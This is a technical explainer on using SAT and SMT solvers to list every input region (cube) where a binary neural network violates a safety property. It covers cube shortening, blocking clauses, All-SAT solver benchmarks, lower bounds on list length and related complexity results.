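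It therefore makes sense to shorten by contradiction first and run the loop only on the literals that remain. Whenever a query ends in a contradiction, the solver can also drop every other literal that the contradiction didn't use. Before each query, one can run the network on a few thousand random inputs from the larger cube. If any of them satisfies the safety property, the literal has to stay and the solver call is unnecessary.

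Kar, Lorini and Masquelier (2026), in *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models*, tested the loop on binary spiking neural networks, whose neurons output single bits like those of BNNs but process an input over several time steps. The inputs were 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. Networks with weights 0 and 1 distinguished three digits, and those with weights −1, 0 and 1 distinguished all ten. The table gives the average time per prime cube and the average number of pixels each cube fixes.

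| Digits | Hidden neurons | Time with SAT | Time with SMT | Pixels fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 11.1 hours | 192 seconds | 98 |
| 3 | 16 | 5.8 hours | 483 seconds | 214 |
| 3 | 32 | 10.7 hours | 491 seconds | 164 |
| 10 | 32 | not given | 1.0 hours | 280 |
| 10 | 64 | not given | 47 minutes | 432 |
| 10 | 128 | not given | 16 minutes | 437 |

The SAT runs were probably slow because of the encoding more than the loop. Kar and colleagues described each neuron by listing the sets of inputs that make it fire, and this list grows exponentially, while their SMT version used integer sums. A sequential counter or a native threshold constraint would avoid this growth. Several minutes per cube is still slow for networks this small if the complete list has thousands of entries. The cubes are also hard to read, with 98 to 437 fixed pixels. The paper's pseudocode checks the cube before removing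 the literal instead of after, so it can return a cube that is too large.

### Prime and shortest cubes

A prime cube has no unnecessary literals, but a much shorter cube may exist for the same input. Suppose a network violates the property exactly when bit a is 1 or 100 other bits are all 1. Starting from the input with all 101 bits set to 1, a loop that tries removing a first will succeed, because the other 100 bits are enough to guarantee a violation. It then can't remove any other literal, so it ends with a prime cube of 100 literals, although the cube (a) has only one and covers 2^99 times as many inputs.

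Finding the shortest cube is a harder problem. To check a given cube, a solver searches for a harmless input inside it. To decide whether a cube with at most m literals exists, it has to search through the possible choices of literals and prove for each choice that no harmless input remains. Ignatiev and colleagues place this problem at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, a class that most researchers believe is harder than NP. The deletion loop needs one solver call per literal, but the search for a shortest cube may need exponentially many calls.

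In practice the search can learn from its failures. Ignatiev and colleagues use an algorithm that starts with the empty cube and asks the solver for a harmless input. It records which literals of the original input that harmless input breaks. Any correct cube must contain at least one of them, because otherwise the harmless input would lie inside it. The algorithm then picks the smallest set of literals that includes at least one from every recorded set, called a minimum hitting set, and tries again. For the input 11011, the search could go like this:

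| Cube tried | Harmless input in it | Literals of 11011 that it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| empty | 00000 | x1, x2, x4, x5 |
| (x1) | 10001 | x2, x4 |
| (x2) | 01010 | x1, x5 |
| (x1, x2) | 11111 | ¬x3 |
| (¬x3, x1, x2) | none | – |

The last cube is correct, and it is the shortest for this input because no smaller set of literals hits all four recorded sets. Finding a minimum hitting set is NP-hard. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) recommends using integer programming or MaxSAT, a version of SAT that satisfies as many clauses as possible, and describes this approach as often more efficient than searching directly for the shortest cube.

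For a complete list, using prime cubes and trying the literals in two or three orders is probably better. This only doubles or triples the number of queries, and it would avoid the worst cases, such as keeping 100 literals where one is enough.

### Why the negated formula is easy to build

Shortening by contradiction needs a formula for the harmless inputs. This formula is generally hard to build when the list leaves out some variables. Suppose a formula F contains the variables X, which the list includes, and Y, which it leaves out. An assignment of X is listed if at least one assignment of Y makes F true, so it is harmless only if every assignment of Y makes F false. A SAT solver searches for one assignment that makes a formula true and can't directly handle a condition on all values of Y.

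Simply negating F gives too strict a condition, which never produces a wrong cube but can miss larger ones. Suppose the formula is (a ∧ ¬b) ∨ (¬a ∧ b) and the list should include only the variable a. For either value of a, giving b the opposite value makes the formula true, so the best possible list is a single cube with no literals. But if the solver finds the model with a true and b false, it needs both literals to contradict the negated formula, which is true when a and b are equal. Dropping b then leaves the cube (a), and the list needs a second entry, (¬a). Möhle and colleagues use this kind of negation in their general method.

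A BNN avoids the difficulty because each input allows only one assignment of Y, so "at least one assignment" and "every assignment" are equivalent. That is why negating the condition on the input and output was enough in the running example. Fried and colleagues do the same with circuits, keeping all gates and negating the output.

This widening works only if the encoding keeps both directions of each neuron's equivalence. With only "if y is true, then h1 or h2 is true", the solver could set y to false for any input, so even the full violating input would not lead to a contradiction.

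The difficulty also returns if the property is itself a claim that something exists. Suppose the list should contain every image that could be misclassified after some small change. The image does not determine the change, so the harmless images are those that are classified correctly after every small change. Listing the misclassified images themselves does not raise this difficulty.

### Prime cubes as explanations

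In explainable AI, an abductive explanation of a classifier's decision is a minimal set of input values that guarantees the decision, whatever the other inputs are. If the decision is a violation, the explanation is a prime cube, which is why so many of the methods for shortening cubes come from work on explanations.

An explanation of a network's answer can also expose a failure. *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, a 2020 paper on explaining such networks, describes a digit classifier that always answers "0" when three particular pixels are white. Making those pixels white in an image of another digit therefore fools the network. Most images with those three pixels white would look like noise, which is one reason to consider cubes relative to a domain.

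Many popular explanation methods give no such guarantee. SHAP, for example, scores the relevance of each input from a sample of cases. Kar and colleagues found that 57 per cent of the pixels SHAP marked as relevant with 10,000 samples had no connection to the hidden layer, and with a million samples the share was still 37 per cent. A prime cube can't contain such a pixel, because changing it never affects the output.

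A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of input variables that can be changed to change the decision. For a correctly classified image, a contrastive explanation with only a few pixels gives an adversarial example, a slightly altered image that the network gets wrong. For a violating input, it gives a minimal repair. The input 11011 has five contrastive explanations: {x3}, {x1, x4}, {x1, x5}, {x2, x4} and {x2, x5}. Flipping x3 closes the guard, which is enough to remove the violation, and flipping any of the four pairs switches off both neurons.

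Every abductive explanation must contain at least one bit from each of these sets, or the repair could be made without leaving the cube. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) states that the abductive explanations are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive ones. In the example, the cube must include ¬x3 because {x3} has only one element. The four pairs can be hit minimally in two ways, by x1 and x2 or by x4 and x5, which give the two prime cubes.

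*On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) derives this duality from the contradiction between an input and the negated decision. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of literals that still produces the contradiction, and a contrastive explanation is a minimal set whose removal resolves it. The paper finds that an abductive explanation takes more solver calls to compute than a contrastive one, which helps explain why the search for the shortest cube collects harmless inputs first.

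These results concern a single input, but Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019) prove a similar result for the whole input space in *On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples*. Every prime cube for a decision disagrees in at least one bit with every prime cube for a different decision, since no input can lie in both. In the running example, the harmless prime cubes are (x3), (¬x1, ¬x4), (¬x1, ¬x5), (¬x2, ¬x4) and (¬x2, ¬x5). They are the negations of the five clauses in the CNF description of the failures, so blocking all five leaves exactly the violating inputs.

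One can therefore compute all prime cubes of one kind from all those of the other, but the two lists may have very different lengths. If the example had 20 neurons instead of two, each firing on its own pair of bits, it would have 20 violating prime cubes and more than a million harmless ones.

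## How does a solver list all regions, and what slows it down?

An ordinary SAT solver stops at the first violating input. To get a complete list, one can run it in a loop on a formula that grows by one clause per round:

1. Solve the violation formula. If it is unsatisfiable, stop.
2. Shorten the violating input to a cube.
3. Record the cube in the list.
4. Add the cube's blocking clause to the formula and go back to step 1.

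For the cube (¬x3, x1, x2), the blocking clause is (x3 ∨ ¬x1 ∨ ¬x2), which is false on exactly the four inputs in the cube.

Yu and colleagues credit this loop to Kenneth McMillan, who introduced it in 2002 for model checking, which automatically verifies that a system such as a circuit never reaches a bad state. One way to do this is to work backwards, collecting all states that lead to a bad state in one step, then all states that lead to those, and so on until no new states appear. If the initial state isn't among them, the system is safe. A missing state could make an unsafe system look safe, so every step needs a complete list, which cubes keep short.

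### Why the loop ends with a complete list

Every cube in the list contains only violating inputs, because shortening a cube never adds a harmless one. A blocking clause excludes only inputs in a recorded cube, so at any point the models of the formula correspond to the violating inputs that the list doesn't cover yet. When the formula becomes unsatisfiable, the list covers every violating input.

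Each round covers at least one new input, the one the solver has just found, so no cube can appear twice. The loop must end because there are only finitely many inputs. It can still take a long time, since a network with n input bits can have up to 2^n violating inputs.

Möhle and colleagues also use the individual steps of the search to prove that it terminates. They describe the solver's state as a list of digits, one per variable, in the order the variables received their values. The digit is 0 for a deduced value, 1 for a decision and 2 for a variable without a value. Unit propagation changes a 2 into a 0, a decision changes a 2 into a 1, and backtracking changes a 1 into a 0 and resets the digits after it to 2. Each step gives a list that comes earlier in dictionary order, and there are only finitely many lists of this length, so the search can't go on forever.

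### The running example in seven, two or three rounds

Without step 2, the loop returns the seven violating inputs of the running example one at a time. Each blocking clause has five literals, such as (¬x1 ∨ ¬x2 ∨ x3 ∨ ¬x4 ∨ ¬x5) for the input 11011. The eighth solver call finds no more violating inputs.

With shortening, the number of rounds depends on whether the cubes may overlap:

| Solver call | Overlapping list | Disjoint list |
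|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11011, shortened to (¬x3, x1, x2) | 11011, shortened to (¬x3, x1, x2) |
| 2 | 01011, shortened to (¬x3, x4, x5) | 01011, shortened to (¬x3, ¬x1, x4, x5) |
| 3 | unsatisfiable | 10011, shortened to (¬x3, x1, ¬x2, x4, x5) |
| 4 | – | unsatisfiable |

In the overlapping version, the second cube must avoid only harmless inputs, so it may include 11011 again. The third call then fails because, with x3 at 0, the first blocking clause stops h1 from firing and the second stops h2. In the disjoint version, each cube must also avoid the inputs already listed.

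### Keeping the cubes disjoint

Shortening by contradiction uses a second formula, which describes the harmless inputs. This formula never changes if the listed regions may overlap, but if they must be disjoint, it also has to describe the inputs already listed. Möhle and colleagues therefore encode every blocking clause twice, once in each formula, and call this a dual encoding.

In the running example, the second formula starts with the clause (x3 ∨ ¬y). After the first round, a new variable t1 stands for the cube (¬x3, x1, x2), and the clause becomes (x3 ∨ ¬y ∨ t1). Three short clauses, (¬t1 ∨ ¬x3), (¬t1 ∨ x1) and (¬t1 ∨ x2), make sure that t1 can be true only inside the cube. The solver then shortens the input 01011 as follows:

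1. Since x1 is false, t1 must be false.
2. Since x3 and t1 are false, y must be false, and therefore h2 must be false too.
3. Since x4 and x5 are true, h2 must be true, which contradicts step 2.

The contradiction uses ¬x1, ¬x3, x4 and x5, so the solver drops only x2. The literal ¬x1 does not contribute to the failure and only keeps the new cube from overlapping the first one. The next round adds a variable t2 to the long clause, and so on.

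This guarantees that the listed regions don't overlap, because a cube that contradicts "harmless or already listed" can't contain a listed input. The drawback is that clauses the solver learned from the second formula may no longer hold in later rounds, because a longer and therefore weaker clause replaces an old one. The violation formula only gains clauses, so everything the solver has learned from it stays valid.

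### When overlap is harmless

Overlap between cubes causes errors in sums of their sizes or probabilities. It is harmless when the list only has to show the causes of failure or decide whether a given input is a violation. Yu and colleagues argue that such tasks don't need a disjoint list. Producing a disjoint list also solves the counting problem, which is probably harder than covering the models.

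They compared the versions on 2,621 formulas, with a limit of one hour and 4 gigabytes of memory per formula. The version that lists full assignments solved 2,076 of them, the one that lists disjoint cubes solved 2,181, and the one that lists overlapping cubes solved 2,238. On 108 formulas that the full-assignment version did not solve, the overlapping version on average listed half as many cubes as the disjoint version and ran 205 times faster. The advantage came mainly from random formulas.

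An overlapping list can contain cubes that other cubes already cover. Suppose a network violates the property when a and b are true, or when a is false and c is true. If the solver first finds the input with all three bits true and drops a, it records the cube (b, c). It still needs (a, b) and (¬a, c) to cover the remaining failures, and together those two cubes include everything in (b, c). The user can remove such redundant cubes at the end by using a solver to check whether a cube contains any input that the others miss. This check involves only the cubes, not the network, so it should be much easier than a verification query.

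### What blocking clauses cost

A solver must never delete a blocking clause, because nothing else in the formula implies it, and without it the solver could return the same region again. Toda and Soh (2015) give this warning in *Implementing Efficient All Solutions SAT Solvers*, a survey of All-SAT solvers, which list all models of a formula. A solver can delete a learned clause, however, because it follows from the rest of the formula, and at worst the solver has to repeat some work.

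Memory use grows with each blocking clause. In the study by Kar and colleagues, the prime cubes of one digit classifier fixed 280 pixels on average. A million blocking clauses of 280 literals each would take about 1.1 gigabytes at four bytes per literal.

Unit propagation also slows down, which matters because it takes up most of a solver's running time. To notice when a clause forces a value, solvers watch two of its literals. When one of them becomes false, the solver has to search the clause for a replacement. An image with 784 bits has 1,568 possible literals, so with a million blocking clauses, each literal would be watched in about 1,300 clauses on average. The solver may have to visit that many clauses every time it sets an input bit. Most visits would not force a value, because a clause with 280 literals forces one only once 279 of them are false.

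Shortening cubes also shortens the blocking clauses, and the list needs fewer cubes. Some solvers add a clause that is even shorter than the negated cube. Suppose the solver in the running example first sets x1 to 0. With x3 also at 0, h1 can't fire, so h2 must fire and x4 and x5 must be 1, while x2 doesn't matter. The list entry is (¬x3, ¬x1, x4, x5), but the single literal x1 is enough as a blocking clause because every violating input with x1 = 0 lies in this cube. The clause also excludes non-violating inputs, but the formula already excludes those.

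Yu and colleagues prove that this is correct in general. In their tests, however, it produced more cubes than the ordinary overlapping version and had a smaller average speed-up over disjoint cubes, 68 compared with 205.

Enumeration also slows down when the solver starts its search from the beginning after each violating input. Toda and Soh reduce the repeated work by storing the previous decisions and making them again as far as the new blocking clause allows.

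For large BNNs, blocking clauses may slow the solver less than the search itself does. If each search takes 25 seconds, the loop finds at most 3,456 cubes a day. At 280 literals per blocking clause, a day's clauses would contain fewer than a million literals in total. The formulas of Narodytska and colleagues had about 5 million clauses before any blocking. Toda and Soh consider blocking clauses a good choice when even one solution is hard to find, which is often the case for BNNs.

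### Searching without blocking clauses

Chronological backtracking makes blocking clauses unnecessary. After finding a violating input, the solver goes back to its most recent decision and flips it. A flipped value means the other branch is finished. When no decision is left to flip, the solver has searched the whole input space.

In the running example, P and Q set x3 to 0 and y to 1 from the start. Suppose the solver decides the other inputs in the order x1, x2, x4, x5, always trying 1 first, and shortens each result as far as the method allows:

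1. It sets x1 and x2 to 1, so h1 fires. It also sets x4 and x5 to 1 and finds the input 11011. The last two decisions are unnecessary, so it drops them and records (¬x3, x1, x2).
2. It flips x2 to 0. Now h1 can't fire, so h2 must fire, which forces x4 and x5 to be 1. It records (¬x3, x1, ¬x2, x4, x5).
3. It flips x1 to 0. Again x4 and x5 must be 1, and x2 is unnecessary. It records (¬x3, ¬x1, x4, x5).

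No decision is left, so the search ends with the same three disjoint cubes as before. The formula has not grown.

The drawback is that the solver can't shorten cubes as much. The second cube contains x1 and ¬x2, although neither contributes to the failure. The solver can't drop ¬x2, because only that flipped value separates this region from the first one. It therefore can't produce the list of two overlapping cubes.

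The order of the decisions also affects the length of the list. If the solver decides x4 before x2, a method that can drop only the most recent decisions has to keep x4 in the first cube, and the list grows to four cubes.

In *Disjoint projected enumeration for SAT and SMT without blocking clauses*, Spallitta, Sebastiani and Biere (2025) reduce this dependence on the order in their solver, TabularAllSAT. Once it has a full assignment, the solver works out which decisions were necessary, returns to the most recent flipped value, and makes only those decisions again, as if it had chosen the best order from the start. The result may still contain superfluous literals, because the solver has to keep everything up to the last flip.

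Plain chronological backtracking can also spend a long time searching regions that contain no solutions. TabularAllSAT avoids much of this by learning clauses from conflicts, as an ordinary CDCL solver does. Conflict analysis needs a reason clause for every value that isn't a decision, but a flipped decision has none. TabularAllSAT reconstructs the missing clause from the earlier decisions when needed, so it doesn't have to store the clause.

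### Difficulties with the formula of a BNN

TabularAllSAT treats a literal as necessary if it is the only true literal in some clause. Like other clause-based shortening, this test keeps too many input bits when the formula has inner variables. In the running example, it would remove no bits, so the solver would list all seven inputs separately.

In their experiments, Spallitta and colleagues convert formulas to CNF in a way that leaves more room for shortening. A BNN would need a similar conversion, or the solver could instead use shortening by contradiction, applied only to decisions made after the last flip.

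TabularAllSAT also has to decide all input bits before any inner variable, because a decision on an inner variable would become part of the boundary between regions. An ordinary solver in a blocking loop can start with a hidden neuron. In the running example, setting h1 to 1 immediately forces x1 and x2 to be 1. Having to decide the inputs first could make the search much longer in a network with hundreds of inputs. TabularAllSAT also cannot use restarts, which help ordinary solvers escape unlucky early decisions.

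### Why overlapping cubes can cause an endless loop

One might try to get shorter cubes by letting the solver drop flipped values as well. Spallitta and colleagues show that the search may then never end. Their example formula is true when at least two of x1, x2 and x3 are true, which is the same vote as in h1:

1. The solver finds 111 and shortens it to (x1, x2).
2. It flips x2 to 0, which forces x3 to be 1. It drops the flipped value and records (x1, x3).
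3. It flips x3 to 0, which forces x2 to be 1. It drops the flipped value and arrives at (x1, x2) again.

The solver alternates between these two cubes forever. It never flips x1, so it never finds the model 011.

Möhle and colleagues have a version that allows overlapping cubes without blocking clauses. It records the short cube but leaves the earlier part of the search as it was. In the example, the solver still records (x1, x3) in step 2, but it keeps x2 at 0 and then flips x1, the only decision left. This leads to 011 and completes the list. The same cube can turn up more than once, which slows the search but doesn't make the list wrong.

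### How the solvers compare

The preprint by Spallitta, Sebastiani and Biere (2024) gives detailed results for 1,910 formulas, with a limit of 1,200 seconds each. Of these, 410 are random formulas with 10 to 50 variables, and the rest come from two standard benchmark sets. Toda and Soh wrote the programs BC, NBC and BDD.

| Solver | Method | Formulas solved |
|---|---|---|
| TabularAllSAT | chronological backtracking with shortening | 1,910 |
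| D4 with ModelGraph | compiles the formula into a graph and reads the cubes from it | 1,910 |
| BDD | stores solved subproblems in a decision diagram | 1,907 |
| NBC | chronological backtracking, full assignments | 1,894 |
| MathSAT5 | blocking clauses with shortening | 1,699 |
| BC | blocking clauses, full assignments | 1,427 |
| BC with partial assignments | blocking clauses with shortening | 1,199 |

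For TabularAllSAT, the cubes always covered as many models as a separate counting program found, which is good evidence that the lists were complete.

Blocking clauses did worse here, but they don't explain all the differences. MathSAT5 uses them too and solved 500 more formulas than BC with partial assignments. Shortening did not always help. It raised the number of random formulas BC solved from 194 to 210, but on one of the standard sets it lowered the number solved from 865 to 636 out of 1,000.

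A second test required projected enumeration, which a BNN also needs because its formula has inner variables. The test used 250 artificial formulas with 25 relevant variables and 100 formulas from a standard set of circuits. TabularAllSAT and D4 with ModelGraph each solved all 350. Dualiza, a solver that works with a formula and its negation, solved 326, and MathSAT5 solved 252. On larger artificial formulas, TabularAllSAT was faster than D4 with ModelGraph and produced fewer cubes.

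The fairest comparison of the two approaches is probably on SMT formulas, which matter for networks with wider numbers. Spallitta and colleagues built an SMT version of their solver that uses MathSAT5, so both programs handle arithmetic in the same way. When both listed full assignments, MathSAT5 ran out of time on several formulas that the new solver finished. With shortening, MathSAT5 produced slightly shorter cubes but became slower as the formulas got harder.

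TabularAllSAT solved 236 of a harder set of 443 formulas, many of them from a model-counting competition. D4 with ModelGraph solved 289 according to the printed total, or 278 according to the sum of the table's two rows. TabularAllSAT used less memory. On most of these formulas, the list had as many entries as there were models, so shortening had removed no literals. Spallitta and colleagues attribute this to the structure of the formulas.

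The reported benchmarks include no neural networks, so the rankings may not hold for BNNs. The circuit benchmarks are the closest match because their formulas also contain inner variables. TabularAllSAT solved all 100 circuit benchmarks and MathSAT5 solved 78. The clause-based shortening of Yu and colleagues did poorly on such formulas, so for a BNN, how the solver shortens its cubes could matter more than whether it uses blocking clauses.

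## How many regions must a complete list contain?

The minimum number of cubes in a complete list depends only on which inputs violate the property, and it can be very large even for a single neuron. Any method that writes out the list must produce at least that many cubes, however fast its solver is. The calculations below follow from the definitions and do not come from a published paper, except where the text names one.

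### The minimum for one neuron

Suppose the network is one neuron, and the property fails exactly when at least k of its n input bits are true. A negative weight would replace a bit by its negation, which doesn't affect the number of cubes. Let C(n, k) be the number of ways to choose k bits out of n. Every complete list then has at least C(n, k) cubes, for the following reasons:

1. A violating cube contains at least k positive literals, such as x1 as opposed to ¬x1. If it had fewer, setting all its free bits to 0 would give an input with fewer than k true bits, which is harmless.
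2. Take an input with exactly k true bits and any violating cube that contains it. The positive literals of the cube must be among the input's k true bits, and by step 1 there are at least k of them, so they are exactly those k bits.
3. Two different inputs with exactly k true bits therefore never lie in the same violating cube. There are C(n, k) such inputs, and each needs a cube of its own.

The argument applies to disjoint and overlapping lists, whether or not their cubes are prime. A list of exactly C(n, k) cubes also exists. It consists of the prime cubes, which are the sets of k positive literals and together cover every violating input. Each prime cube contains an input with exactly k true bits that no other prime cube covers, so all of them are needed. For the neuron h1 = [x1 + x2 + x3 ≥ 2], the list is (x1, x2), (x1, x3) and (x2, x3).

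The direct CNF encoding of a neuron grows in the same way. The sequential counter encoding stays short by using auxiliary variables, but a list of input regions can't include them.

### Majority votes

The minimum is largest when the threshold is about half the number of inputs. The table shows majority votes on an odd number of bits, with the size of the sequential counter for comparison.

| Input bits | Threshold | Clauses in the counter | Violating inputs | Cubes in the shortest list |
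|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 50 | 16 | 10 |
| 21 | 11 | 874 | 1,048,576 | 352,716 |
| 101 | 51 | 20,354 | about 1.3 × 10^30 | about 2 × 10^29 |

A solver could read the formula for 101 bits in a fraction of a second, but writing out the complete list of cubes would take about six trillion years at a billion cubes per second. One neuron is therefore enough to cause the exponential growth from CNF to DNF that Möhle and colleagues warn about.

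Shortening the blocking clauses hardly helps here. For n input bits, it reduces the number of entries by a factor of about √(πn/8) compared with listing every violating input separately. That factor is about 3 for 21 bits and 6 for 101 bits. For 783 bits, about as many as in a small black-and-white image, it is still below 18.

The list needs every prime cube of the 21-bit vote, even though each one leaves ten bits free and covers 1,024 inputs. The cubes overlap heavily, with an average violating input lying in 344 of them and the input with all 21 bits true lying in every one. But each cube also covers one input that no other cube does, so none can be left out.

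### Disjoint cubes at no extra cost

In the running example, the shortest disjoint list had three cubes and the shortest overlapping list had two, but for a single neuron the two minimums are equal. The disjoint list can be built by reading each violating input from left to right and stopping at the k-th true bit. The cube fixes every bit up to and including that one and leaves the rest free. For h1, this gives (x1, x2), (x1, ¬x2, x3) and (¬x1, x2, x3).

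No input lies in two of these cubes, because its k-th true bit has only one position. To count the cubes, set the free bits of each one to 0. This gives an input with exactly k true bits, and every such input comes from exactly one cube, so there are C(n, k) cubes. For the majority vote on five bits, they are distributed as follows:

| Position of the third true bit | Cubes | Inputs in each cube | Inputs covered |
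|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 5 | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| Total | 10 | – | 16 |

Chronological backtracking produces this list if it decides the bits in order, tries 1 first and drops the decisions after the k-th true bit. Disjointness requires longer cubes, which fix 4.5 bits on average here, compared with three for each prime cube.

### When lists stay short

When there are many inputs, C(n, k) is small only if k is very close to 0 or n. With 784 inputs, a threshold of 1 needs 784 cubes, a threshold of 2 needs 306,936, and a threshold of 3 needs about 80 million. A threshold of 784 needs one cube, and a threshold of 782 needs 306,936. The list is short at these high thresholds only because failures are rare. With a threshold of 782 there are 307,721 violating inputs, so shortening saves only 785 entries.

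Sparse connections also limit the length of the list. A neuron with 10 input bits needs at most 252 cubes, however many inputs the network has, and one with 20 needs at most 184,756. Narodytska and colleagues prune the network by setting small weights to 0, which could shorten the list as well as the formula.

How the neurons combine matters just as much. Suppose a network has 20 hidden neurons, each taking a majority vote of its own three input bits. If the property fails when any neuron fires, 60 cubes are enough, three for each neuron. If it fails only when all 20 fire, each cube must combine one of the three from every neuron, so the list needs 3^20 cubes, or about 3.5 billion.

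A property that fixes most of the input bits gives the most reliable limit on the number of cubes. Without its precondition, the running example would need six cubes for y = 1, three from each hidden neuron. The precondition x3 = 0 leaves only two of them. If m bits remain free, a network of any depth needs at most 2^(m−1) cubes, because the inputs can be grouped into pairs that differ only in the last free bit, and each pair needs at most one cube, whether one or both of its inputs violate the property. With 20 free bits, the limit is 524,288 cubes.

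Many useful properties fix far fewer bits. The trojan property of Baluta and colleagues fixes only the pixels that contain the trigger pattern, so most of the image usually remains free. Robustness properties fix no bits, although a small Hamming ball limits the list because it contains few inputs.

### From one neuron to a deep network

A deep BNN can need as many cubes as a single neuron. If every neuron in the first layer computes the same majority function of all the inputs, the later layers can pass the result on. This works even if no weight is 0, so no method can guarantee a short list for every BNN of a given size.

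A BNN with one hidden layer can reach the general maximum of 2^(n−1) regions. Suppose the property fails exactly when an odd number of the n input bits are true. Flipping any bit of a violating input makes it safe, so no violating cube has a free bit, and each of the 2^(n−1) violating inputs needs its own entry. To compute this, the network uses n hidden neurons, where the k-th tests whether at least k bits are true. The output neuron gives them alternating weights +1 and −1, so the sum is 1 for an odd number of true bits and 0 for an even number.

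But a network full of majority votes may need only a short list. Suppose one hidden neuron fires when at least three of five bits are true, another fires when at least three are false, and the property fails when either fires. Covering the inputs that make one particular neuron fire takes ten cubes. But one of the two fires on every input, so a single cube with no literals covers all the violations. The one-neuron bound assumes that every combination of the neuron's inputs can occur, which is true for input bits but often false for the outputs of hidden neurons.

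One can get a lower bound for a trained network without listing any regions. Fixing the bits on which two violating inputs agree gives the smallest cube that contains both. If this cube contains a harmless input, so does every other cube that contains both, and the list must cover the two inputs with different cubes. In the running example, 11000 and 00011 agree only on x3 = 0. The cube (¬x3) contains the harmless input 00000, so the list must contain at least two cubes.

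The same test works on a larger sample. If it finds a harmless input between every two of 1,000 violating inputs, the complete list has at least 1,000 cubes. There are 499,500 pairs to test, but each test only requires running the network on some inputs between the two. This is worth doing before starting an enumeration that might never finish. If the test finds no harmless input between a pair, the result is inconclusive, because the test may have missed one.

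The length of the prime cubes gives another estimate. In one of the digit classifiers that Kar and colleagues examined, the prime cubes fixed 280 pixels on average. If every cube for a certain answer fixes at least 280 pixels, each cube covers at most 2^−280 of all inputs. If the network gives that answer on a tenth of all inputs, a complete list for the answer then has at least 0.1 × 2^280 cubes, or about 2 × 10^83.

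The true number could be much smaller, because these cubes came from images of real digits, and a few short cubes elsewhere could cover most of the inputs. For example, the digit classifier always answers "0" when three particular pixels are white, and the cube that fixes those three pixels covers an eighth of all possible images. Still, a complete list over an image classifier's whole input space looks hopeless when cubes fix hundreds of pixels. Small controllers with a few dozen input bits are a more realistic target.

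### Numbers as inputs

When inputs are numbers, the way they are written in bits can lengthen the list even if the failure region is simple. Suppose a network fails whenever an 8-bit sensor reading lies between 1 and 254. In ordinary binary notation, a cube that fixes the leading bits describes a block of consecutive values. The interval splits into 14 such prefix cubes:

- 1, 2–3, 4–7, 8–15, 16–31, 32–63 and 64–127
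- 128–191, 192–223, 224–239, 240–247, 248–251, 252–253 and 254

If the failure region is a box in which three readings all lie between 1 and 254, the list has 14^3 = 2,744 prefix cubes. With ten readings, it has about 289 billion.

Overlapping cubes of other shapes reduce the number. Every value from 1 to 254 has both a 1 and a 0 among its eight bits, so some 1 is directly followed by a 0 if the bits are read in a circle. Eight cubes with two literals each, one for each position of the 1, therefore cover the interval. No shorter list does, because the values 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128 each need a different cube. The box with three readings then takes 8^3 = 512 cubes. But these cubes can be hard to interpret. For example, the one that fixes only the third bit to 1 and the fourth to 0 selects four separate blocks of values.

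A thermometer (unary) encoding describes the same interval with two literals, t1 and ¬t255. The box becomes a single cube with six literals, but the input takes 765 bits instead of 24.

This only works if the shortening step ignores bit patterns that aren't valid thermometer codes. The cube (t1, ¬t255) contains many of them, such as those where t2 is false and t3 is true. If the formula for harmless inputs includes these patterns, no cube can have more than one free bit per reading, and a single interval needs 127 cubes. Both the violation formula and the formula for harmless inputs must therefore keep the clauses that put the true bits first.

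No encoding helps much if the failure region has a slanted boundary. Suppose the network fails when three readings from 0 to 255 add up to at least 255. With thermometer bits, each cube describes a box, and the readings at its lowest corner must add up to at least 255. Each of the 32,896 combinations that add up to exactly 255 therefore needs its own box, even though a single inequality defines the region.

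### Counting can be hard when the list is short

Even a short list can be hard to compute, since finding out that a list is empty or has a single entry is NP-hard. The violating inputs can also be easy to count when the list is far too long to enumerate. For a majority vote on 101 bits, for example, they are half of all inputs by symmetry.

Baluta and colleagues prove that counting the violating inputs is #P-hard, using the kind of two-layer network that also makes finding a violation hard. It has one "or" neuron for each clause of an arbitrary CNF formula and an "and" neuron that takes all their outputs as input. If the property fails when the network outputs 1, the violating inputs are exactly the formula's satisfying assignments. Any method that counts violations for every BNN, or lists them as disjoint regions, could therefore count the satisfying assignments of every CNF formula.

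The CNF description of the failures in the running example, ¬x3 ∧ (x1 ∨ x4) ∧ (x1 ∨ x5) ∧ (x2 ∨ x4) ∧ (x2 ∨ x5), gives a network with five hidden neurons. This network differs from the original but has the same seven violating inputs.

The published proof needs two small corrections. It counts a clause as satisfied when the sum is at least 0, which holds even when every literal is false, so the test should be "greater than 0". The proof also gives each occurrence of a literal its own input. The formula above has nine occurrences of five variables, so its network would have 81 violating inputs instead of seven. The counts match if a precondition forces all copies of a variable to be equal, or if each variable has a single input connected only to the neurons whose clauses contain it.

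Approximating the count is also hard in the worst case. Baluta and colleagues point out that no randomised method can approximate it efficiently for every BNN and every desired accuracy unless NP = RP. That equality would mean every problem in NP has a fast randomised algorithm, which most researchers doubt.

### The complexity results of 2026

In October 2026, AI systems refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption that the time to solve SAT formulas with three literals per clause grows exponentially with the number of variables n. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than n. The algorithm also counts the satisfying assignments.

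This changes the best known growth rate of computing time for the problem that the #P-hardness proof starts from, but that rate is still far from polynomial. The proof still holds because it only shows how to turn one counting problem into another. The C(n, k) bound also still holds because it doesn't depend on any assumption about computing time.

The new growth rate also depends on all the variables in the formula, not just the inputs. The image networks of Narodytska and colleagues had 784 inputs, but their formulas had about 1.4 million variables on average. An algorithm whose running time is subexponential in 1.4 million variables could easily be slower than trying all 2^784 inputs.

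OpenAI found a similar algorithm at about the same time. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, that no version of the refutation algorithm will ever beat CDCL solvers in practice.

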